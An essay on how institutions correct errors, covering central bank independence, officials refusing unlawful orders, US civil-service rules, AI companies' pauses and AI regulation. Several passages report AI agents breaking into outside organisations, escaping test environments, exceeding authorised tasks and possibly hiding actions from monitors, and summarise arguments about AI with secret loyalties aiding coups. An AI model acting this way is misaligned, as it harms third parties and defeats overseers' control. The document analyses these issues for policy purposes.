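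Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no clear loss of growth. Adam Posen objected that the political strength of banks and other lenders who dislike inflation might explain both the independence and the low inflation. In some countries, legal independence also seems to give a central bank little independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that it did not predict inflation in developing countries, although frequent changes of governor did. Turkey's president dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021 and pressed for lower interest rates while prices rose. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022, though expensive imported energy was partly responsible.

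Independence doesn't prevent mistakes, and it makes them harder for elected politicians to correct. The American and British central banks were slow to raise interest rates in 2021, and inflation peaked the next year at about 9% and 11%. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should give independent bodies only tasks with a clear goal, and should reserve the big decisions about who gains and who loses for themselves. Britain roughly follows this division, with the government setting the inflation target and the Bank choosing the interest rate.

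### Officials who refuse

In September 1972 President Richard Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe.

Refusal is most powerful when an abuse needs many people. If it needs 20 officials who decide independently, and each has a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is only about 36%. But a leader who can replace those who refuse only has to find others who will obey. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next man in line carried out the order. The public outcry then forced Nixon to accept a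 new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

Resistance from within the state worked faster in South Korea. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some officers held back from carrying out orders to drag members out, and the members voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited that vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties passively.

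Research on ordinary officials finds much less resistance than these cases suggest. Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan (2023) interviewed American federal staff during Trump's first term and found that most were uneasy but cautious, and kept working within the chain of command. Joana Story, Gabriela Lotta and Gustavo Tavares (2023) studied Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro, whose government attacked parts of its own civil service, and found that officials with abusive, politically appointed bosses tended to withdraw and keep quiet. Christian Schuster and colleagues (2022), also studying Brazil, found that people strongly committed to public service were more willing to object to a harmful policy or even sabotage it.

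Rosemary O'Leary's *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006) collects cases of American officials resisting by leaking documents, working slowly and quietly helping outside groups to sue. Nobody knows how often these tactics work, because a successful refusal may leave no trace. Walters's list became public only because Congress was already investigating Nixon.

### The democratic objection

Voters did not choose these officials and cannot remove them. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), a rule that weakens job protection for some American officials, argues that a president must be able to carry out the programme voters endorsed without "antidemocratic, unaccountable bureaucratic resistance". This objection is serious, even for people who admire Walters. San Francisco police officers appear to have worked less under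 an elected prosecutor they disliked, and they may well have believed they were protecting the public.

Officials who disagree with the president can raise the government's costs even without sabotage. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu (2023) found that cost overruns on American government contracts were about 8% higher when the official in charge belonged to a different party from the president. They thought low morale was the likely reason.

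Several countries try to separate lawful dissent from sabotage by making officials object openly. A German civil servant who doubts that an order is legal must tell her superior and then, if necessary, the next superior up. If the second superior confirms the order, the civil servant must carry it out, unless it is plainly criminal or violates human dignity. In Britain, the top official in a department can object that a project is poor value for money and demand a written instruction from the minister. The official then obeys, and the instruction normally becomes public. American law protects federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, but not those who refuse because they think a policy is unwise.

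The legal scholar Jennifer Nou (2019) compares justified refusal by officials to civil disobedience, in which people break a rule publicly and accept the consequences. Openness helps because voters can judge both the order and the refusal, whereas covert resistance makes it hard for them to tell who caused a failure. This approach works less well if the leader also controls the people who decide what is legal, because an official may have to decide whether to obey before any independent court has ruled.

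### American officials lose protection

The new American rule, which took effect in March 2026, created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for permanent staff who influence policy. The government still hires them on merit, but it can dismiss them at will, and they can't appeal. According to the Office of Personnel Management, 94% of the 40,500 comments it received opposed the plan.

The agency had estimated that about 50,000 posts would move into the category, but WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) reports that Trump's order of 3 June covered about 8,000. That is only 0.4% of a workforce of two million, but it roughly tripled the number of people the president could dismiss freely, previously about 4,000 political appointees. The order also covers people whose objections would matter most. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring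 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career* lists officials who write regulations, lawyers who help set policy and the heads of agency units.

The administration points out that the order forbids dismissals for political affiliation. It also argues in its rule that the reformers of 1883 deliberately left officials open to dismissal, since a president who can't give a job to a supporter has little reason to fire the person who holds it. No official could appeal against dismissal until 1944, when Congress gave veterans that right. This history weakens the claim that merit hiring depends on strong job protection, but it has less bearing on whether officials will refuse an unlawful order, because fewer will refuse if they know they could lose their jobs tomorrow. The ban on punishing whistleblowers remains, but the employing agencies will now enforce it for these staff instead of the separate Office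 of Special Counsel, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *OPM Finalizes Schedule Policy/Career Rule to Strengthen Accountability* (2026). A whistleblower would therefore have to seek protection from the agency she had accused. Critics had lawsuits pending in at least two courts when Trump signed the order, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*.

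The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed protection from a more senior group of officials. By law, presidents could dismiss the five commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the dismissals were lawful, because the commission exercises executive power and the Constitution gives all such power to the president. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the restriction. Courts had at first applied that decision broadly to multi-member boards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*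 (2026) notes, so the ruling reaches well beyond the FTC.

The majority's main democratic argument, which resembles Popper's, is that if one elected person answers for everything the executive does, voters know whom to blame and can remove him. The majority added that independent agencies were never free of politics, because they tended to depend more on Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but warned that the president now controls agencies to which Congress had given wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed no president would control them.

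The Court left open whether the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, or to specialised courts such as the Tax Court. On the same day, in a narrow ruling, it found that Trump had dismissed a member of the Federal Reserve's board without giving her a chance to argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

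The administration has also cited the president's constitutional powers directly to dismiss career staff. In June, a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to such dismissals (Wagner, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, 2026). In October, a trial judge, Jesse Furman, rejected the administration's claim that the civil service law takes away presidential power (Wagner, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers*, 2026). Another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's case go ahead in December, so the limits of this power remain unsettled.

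### Replacing officials with AI

People who seize power have always depended on soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse to help. A leader can dismiss those who refuse, but he still needs somebody to do their work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader would need very few human supporters if advanced AI systems could do these jobs and obeyed him. They also warn that somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and that a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself.

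In the earlier calculation, twenty officials who each obey 95% of the time and decide separately will all obey only 36% of the time. Twenty copies of one AI system are likely to make the same decision, so the chance that all of them obey may be close to 95%. This uniformity could also protect the public. If developers reliably train a system to refuse unlawful orders, every copy will refuse, and a leader can't go from one to the next until one obeys, as Nixon did with his officials. He could still try to retrain the system, which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want independent checks for hidden loyalties and safeguards against any one person controlling the systems. Their argument is a forecast that depends on AI becoming able to replace most of the people a seizure of power requires, including those who guard buildings and keep the computers running.

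A leader might also exploit AI that a well-meaning government had installed. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that uses AI to help make decisions and adds a review procedure that passes or flags each decision. The procedure needs standard criteria and written records to handle many cases consistently. A later government with worse intentions inherits the procedure, and its officials can learn what passes by redrafting a doubtful order until it does.

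Suppose one draft in 100 would pass review, weaken a democratic check and survive long enough to matter. A government that can submit ten drafts in each of 20 offices has an 87% chance of at least one success. If it can submit only two drafts in each office, its chance falls to 33%.

Standard procedures also make openly illegal acts easier to detect, so they can either raise or lower the overall risk of abuse. The next table uses invented numbers in Peterson's formula for that overall risk, 1 − (1 − risk of open abuse)(1 − risk of abuse that passes review).

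| Degree of standardisation | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that abuse passes review and succeeds | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| One quarter | 25% | 10% | 32% |
| Half | 15% | 18% | 30% |
| Three quarters | 10% | 26% | 33% |
| Full | 8% | 33% | 38% |

The first steps reduce the total risk by stopping the most blatant abuses, but later steps add little deterrence and keep making the procedure easier to learn. Peterson therefore distinguishes records that help outside overseers, which lower the risk, from uniform criteria that help insiders, which raise it. He proposes limiting how many versions officials can submit, keeping review separate from the power to act on its results, and making decisions quick to challenge and reverse. He also expects governments to expand their use of AI during a budget crisis and undo only part of the expansion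 afterwards, because rebuilding the procedures is expensive.

Peterson's model shows only that reform can backfire in this way, and he has not tested its predictions on real governments. The turning point depends on his assumption that deterrence improves less with each step, and he accepts that the turning point may disappear if clearer rules leave fewer doubtful cases to exploit. Ordinary paper procedures can have the same weakness, but he thinks AI makes it worse because one system can cover so many kinds of decision.

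He also argues that an AI reviewer removes the chance that a clerk will refuse an order, leak it or warn a rival office. But his formulas leave out human officials, including the corrupt ones who would have helped the leader, so we can't use his model to estimate how much protection a government would lose by replacing officials with AI.

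## Can an AI company correct itself when correction costs it its lead?

Companies, like rulers, may resist a change because they profit from the present arrangement. Kenneth Arrow made this point about monopolists, and Acemoglu and Robinson adapted it for their theory of rulers. Suppose a company earns 60 a year from its product and could earn 100 from a better one that would replace it. The better product would add only 40 to the company's profits but would earn a newcomer the full 100. If the product costs 50 a year to develop, the newcomer will develop it and the incumbent won't. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, credits Jean Tirole with naming this the replacement effect.

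Arrow's reasoning assumes that nobody else will launch the product if the incumbent doesn't. If a rival is ready to launch it, and competition would leave the incumbent with 20 and the rival with 50, the incumbent gains 80 by launching first. The rival gains only 50, so the incumbent now has more reason to hurry than the rival does. Economists call this motive pre-emption.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured how hard disk makers were influenced between 1981 and 1998 by two motives, reluctance to take sales from their own products and the desire to pre-empt rivals. Desktop computers used 5.25-inch disks in the 1980s and 3.5-inch disks in the 1990s, and firms that made only the larger size had disappeared by about 2000. In Igami's model, firms choose each year whether to keep selling the old disk, adopt the new one or leave the industry. He estimated their costs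 and profits from trade records, then recalculated the industry's history as if firms had ignored one motive at a time. Established makers could adopt the new disks more cheaply than newcomers and had strong reasons to pre-empt them, yet they adopted later. Their reluctance to take sales from their own older disks explains at least 57% of this gap in timing.

In an earlier draft, Igami (2011) suggested that much of what researchers call organisational inertia may really be this protection of existing sales. His result is a reason not to blame routines whenever a large firm is slow. But the model assumes that firms correctly foresee how their industry will develop, so it can't identify managers who misjudged the new disks.

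AI companies release new models in quick succession, presumably because rivals are close behind, even though each model takes customers from the company's previous one. In this respect they don't look like slow incumbents. But a company that hurries to release before its rivals do also has a strong reason not to stop when something goes wrong.

Suppose a company finds a fault in its training methods that has a 5% chance of causing an accident. The accident would cost the company 400 and everybody else 4,000. Fixing the fault means pausing for a month, which would cost the company 30 in lost sales and lost lead. On average, the pause would save the company only 20, so it carries on, even though the pause would save the company and the public a total of 220. If its rivals paused too, the month might cost the company only 10, and it would pause.

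### Why an AI project is hard to pause

Organizational problems, as well as self-interest, can keep an AI company from correcting itself. Some companies plan to use today's systems to help make the next generation safe, test each new system before going further, and pause if the next step looks too dangerous. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues that companies may fail to pause when they should, even if the technical work succeeds.

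Halting a project is difficult partly because the manager must decide what its staff will do instead. If he tells them to do nothing, they lose heart and start to worry about their jobs, and if he lets them choose their own work, they may carry on with the research he wanted to stop. Researchers who disagree with the pause can also leave and continue at a rival. Staff who don't believe in the danger will do only the minimum that a safety procedure requires, much as Meyer and Rowan's organisations adopted reforms on paper, and engineers have met enough pointless procedures to be suspicious of new ones. The warning signs may also be ambiguous, and people often miss subtle problems, especially when noticing them would mean abandoning a major plan.

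The post relies mostly on its author's experience as a manager and on conversations with people at AI companies. It also describes Genesis Health System, an American hospital group that reported a large fall in serious safety failures after about eight years of changing its management and culture. The author doubts the figures and points out that hospitals have an easier task, because they soon find out when a mistake has killed a patient.

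This evidence only weakly supports the claim that companies which don't put these problems among their top three priorities will eventually cause a catastrophe. The more modest claims about momentum, rules and warning signs are easier to check against what AI companies have done since.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

The first big test came eight months after the post. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 added a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled this company and had a duty to put its mission of making AI benefit humanity ahead of investors' profits. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

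Microsoft, which had committed about 13 billion dollars to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at around 86 billion dollars. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

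The board had legal power over OpenAI, but the staff and Microsoft had the actual power, since the company was worth little without its researchers. OpenAI also failed Popper's test, because its procedure for removing a leader didn't work when the board used it.

It is less clear that the board was correcting an error. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI's board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

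In December 2024 the company then proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would give up control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit. Under the version completed that October, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can dismiss the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release.

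The foundation still has the formal power to correct the company. But it also received a stake of about 26%, so a long pause would cost it money as well. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so foundation directors who wanted to overrule the company would mostly have been reversing their own decisions.

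### Safety policies that companies can rewrite

In 2023, Anthropic tried to bind itself with a written policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what those models could do. The third version of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

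Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This argument has some merit, because a company that stops alone bears all the losses of stopping and may prevent very little if a rival makes the same mistake a month later. Anthropic also named a condition under which it would act differently, as one would expect if its disagreement were real.

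But Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead. It also gave up its promise to pause in the very situation the promise was meant for. Such a pledge requires no sacrifice while nobody is close behind, and if a company can drop it when competition gets harder, outsiders have little reason to rely on it, just as a former king has little reason to rely on his successor's promise of a pension.

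OpenAI had given itself similar leeway in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to allow weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies can also tighten their rules. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked another company. Whether a company loosens or tightens its rules, it is still writing the rules it has to follow.

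### The pauses of 2026

That attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its technical report.

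Anthropic had a similar problem. According to the Anadolu Agency, it disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Anthropic and OpenAI then both stopped part of their work, and OpenAI did so again in September.

| Company | What it stopped | What came before | Who brought the fault to light | How long it stopped |
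|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Training of its latest models for release | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | Models broke into three organisations | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days, by its own count |
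| OpenAI, September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks | OpenAI's internal tests | No new date announced in September |

Accounts of the September pause differ slightly. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, but OpenAI didn't confirm this. OpenAI later said it paused training because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

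ANI reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Eleven days earlier was 20 September, when an agent got past the company's internet controls, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI first stopped the training run involved and later stopped its other work. If the wider halt began only on 25 September, when the public heard of it, it lasted about six days.

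OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from their closed test environments. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before it resumed, and that it found no easy way that agents could have reached the internet while hiding from its monitors.

The two companies can stop, which counts against the strongest version of the argument about momentum. OpenAI halted training and its researchers' use of its best models, in an industry where a few weeks can matter. The most impressive case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after internal tests raised the problem, according to a September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI therefore gave up a planned release before any customer had suffered harm.

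But these stops were all short. For a company whose nearest rival is 90 days behind, an 11-day stop uses up about an eighth of its lead. The LessWrong post was about indefinite pauses, which nobody has tried yet. It was also about warning signs that people could explain away, but most of the warning signs in 2026 weren't ambiguous. A break-in at another company is hard to overlook once the victim has announced it.

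A company that cared only about itself might have paused too. In the earlier calculation, it carries on because the pause costs 30 and saves 20. If a public break-in raises its estimate of the chance of an accident from 5% to 10%, the pause saves 40 and becomes the more profitable choice. Lawsuits and angry customers would increase the savings further. Even the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came after a summer of scandals, when releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would have been a commercial risk and OpenAI could still sell the previous model.

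The company also decided alone when to resume training. It did so on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, reported several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

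A fair count would also include the warnings that did not lead to a pause, but nobody outside the companies has a list of those. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November California sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control" and of a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these claims yet, and many of the incidents may have been too small to justify a pause. But the incidents suggest that failing to notice errors was at least as serious a problem as any reluctance to act on them.

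### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators could help with that failure if they see enough. Companies used to give them a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents.

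On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and promised to place independent evaluators inside his company with roughly the same access as employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies later signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside evaluation.

The promises became narrower once negotiations started. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and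 OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. Fear of leaks is reasonable when evaluators may work for several rivals, but the details a company most wants to keep secret can also be evidence of how risky its model is.

The agreements that followed differ a good deal.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
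| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of models from OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | The first phase focuses on that one run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people on site for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to and can withhold information |
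| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. The company can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Ministers face the same problem with their departments, and companies have seldom offered so much to solve it voluntarily.

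OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators, whom OpenAI admitted voluntarily, but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The article notes that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they didn't trust. Having six people for four months is a large improvement on that.

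The limits on talking to staff may matter more than the number of days. Employees, like Argyris's plant managers, often know of a fault long before it appears in any report. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to take safety concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts without retaliation. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released former employees from agreements that barred them from criticising the company, after the news site Vox exposed the agreements.

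In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Both accounts could be partly true, since a rule against sharing confidential material may cover the very information an evaluator needs. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals could keep more information from evaluators than any redaction would.

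OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, a principle described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. It would be harder to defend for a finding that the company should have stopped training, because training might be over by the time the public read it.

Evaluators cannot order a halt, just as the American safety board has no power to move a helicopter route. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if companies do not give the findings much weight when deciding what to build next.

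## What stands in the way of correcting public rules for AI?

A government can order a company to stop, which no evaluator can do. But legislators are writing rules for AI systems that change every few months, so those rules will contain mistakes too. Who can fix the mistakes varies widely from place to place.

| Place | Main rules and bodies for advanced AI | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities enforce | Parliament and the member states, on a proposal from the Commission; the Commission itself for some thresholds and lists |
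| United States, federal | Executive orders and a voluntary accord, but no general AI statute | The president and the companies that signed; Congress for anything binding |
| US states | Statutes, such as incident reporting in California and safety audits in Illinois | State legislatures and governors; Congress could override them |
| Britain | The AI Security Institute, which tests models with the companies' consent | Ministers; binding powers would need an act of Parliament |
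| China | Regulations on generative AI from the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | The agencies that issued them, under the party's direction |

Outside China, the rules that are easiest to change also bind companies least. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that British ministers set up their AI institute without legislation in November 2023 and renamed it 15 months later, dropping bias and discrimination from its remit. Ministers could improve the remit just as quickly, but the institute can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

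### Who gains from the present rules

Developers benefit from the federal arrangement in the United States. When the White House announced its industry accord in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Many technology companies want Congress to preempt the growing number of state AI laws, meaning that a federal law would override them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster use of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

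State politicians would lose power if Congress passed a proposed three-year ban on new state AI rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes the ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He argues that states can try different approaches and show Congress what works, and he may be right even though he is defending his own legislature's authority.

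Democrats considered creating a special House committee on AI after winning both chambers in November, but some incoming heads of existing committees lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The AI bills before Congress could cause similar rivalry between departments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one that would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous model, another that would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown, and a third that would halt advanced development until a new federal agency exists. A department that gained one of these powers would have a reason to oppose moving it later.

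Auditors can also become incumbents. Once a law requires audits, auditors' income depends on that law, and they have little reason to report that the audits achieve nothing. If a state approves only a few audit firms, those firms also gain by keeping the list short, much as taxi owners gain from a limit on licences.

### How companies influence their regulators

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve those it regulates instead of the public. It can happen through bribery, but also through subtler means. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. The experts mentioned agenda-setting (15 of them), advocacy such as lobbying (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). They mostly worried that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The interviews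 don't measure how often capture happens.

Companies have influence because they know more about their models than any official does. Britain's institute depends on companies for the models it tests. Its staff can see, without anyone threatening them, that if they criticise a company harshly, they might not get its next model.

The movement of people between government and AI companies has a similar effect. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the AI company Mistral and argued against strict rules for general-purpose models while France was negotiating the AI Act in 2023. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. But regulators who hired nobody from industry would struggle to understand the models. The British institute relies heavily on researchers recruited from AI companies to test them.

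People who share a training and a social circle may come to share an outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. An official who admires AI researchers and meets them every week may come to regard their view of a risk as informed and a trade union's as uninformed, even though the official gains nothing by favoring the researchers.

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million in 2025. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, raised even more that year, $125 million, to support election candidates who favour lighter regulation. The industry isn't united, however, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

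The industry doesn't always win. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the CCIA had asked him to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reports. But an industry that prefers no federal statute gets that outcome without winning any votes, as long as Congress doesn't pass one.

Companies can also persuade a regulator because they are right. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted to cause this shift. Most accusations of capture in AI policy establish only that the industry lobbied.

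### Ball's case against a single regulator

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, thinks capture by AI companies is only part of the danger. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he argues that a central AI regulator would attract every group whose income AI threatens, including doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies. For instance, a lawyers' association might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer check any legal document AI drafts. Ball calls such a regulator a "legal chokepoint" and a monopoly. It would also be an incumbent, since its staff and budget would depend on having sole charge of AI.

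Ball adds that government agencies adopt technology slowly and that Congress often underfunds them. The office that controls exports of AI chips lacked money and modern computer systems, even though both parties supported its work. He also thinks that choosing between the interests of consumers and those of threatened professions is political, so legislatures should do it openly instead of leaving it to a technical agency.

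Under his alternative, a government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write safety standards and audit developers about once a year. Developers could choose a body or stay out of the scheme. Those that met their chosen body's standards could not be sued for harm caused by other people's misuse of their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They could still be sued for harm from their own use of a model, so the scheme would not protect a company whose AI agents broke into another firm during a test.

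Developers might pick the most lenient body. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. Suppose a strict body costs a developer 20 a year and a lenient one costs 5, but losing protection would cost 300. The lenient body saves the developer 15 a year, which is 5% of 300, so the developer will choose it if it thinks the chance of revocation is below 5% a year. If the lenient body certifies four of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits at once. The commission might therefore be most reluctant to revoke the licences of bodies that certify the largest developers.

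Experience with other private inspectors supports this worry. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported false readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Ball proposes limiting private bodies' ties to the industry, but developers would still choose who audits them.

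Protection from lawsuits could also hide errors. In the Horizon case, the Post Office disclosed its evidence only when a lawsuit forced it to. Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to regulate a technology with so many uses, because juries without expertise would set the standards one accident at a time. That is a strong argument against relying on lawsuits alone, but lawsuits also uncover evidence. To do the same, a private body would need the power to demand internal records and a duty to publish what it found.

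### Two California bills on private auditors

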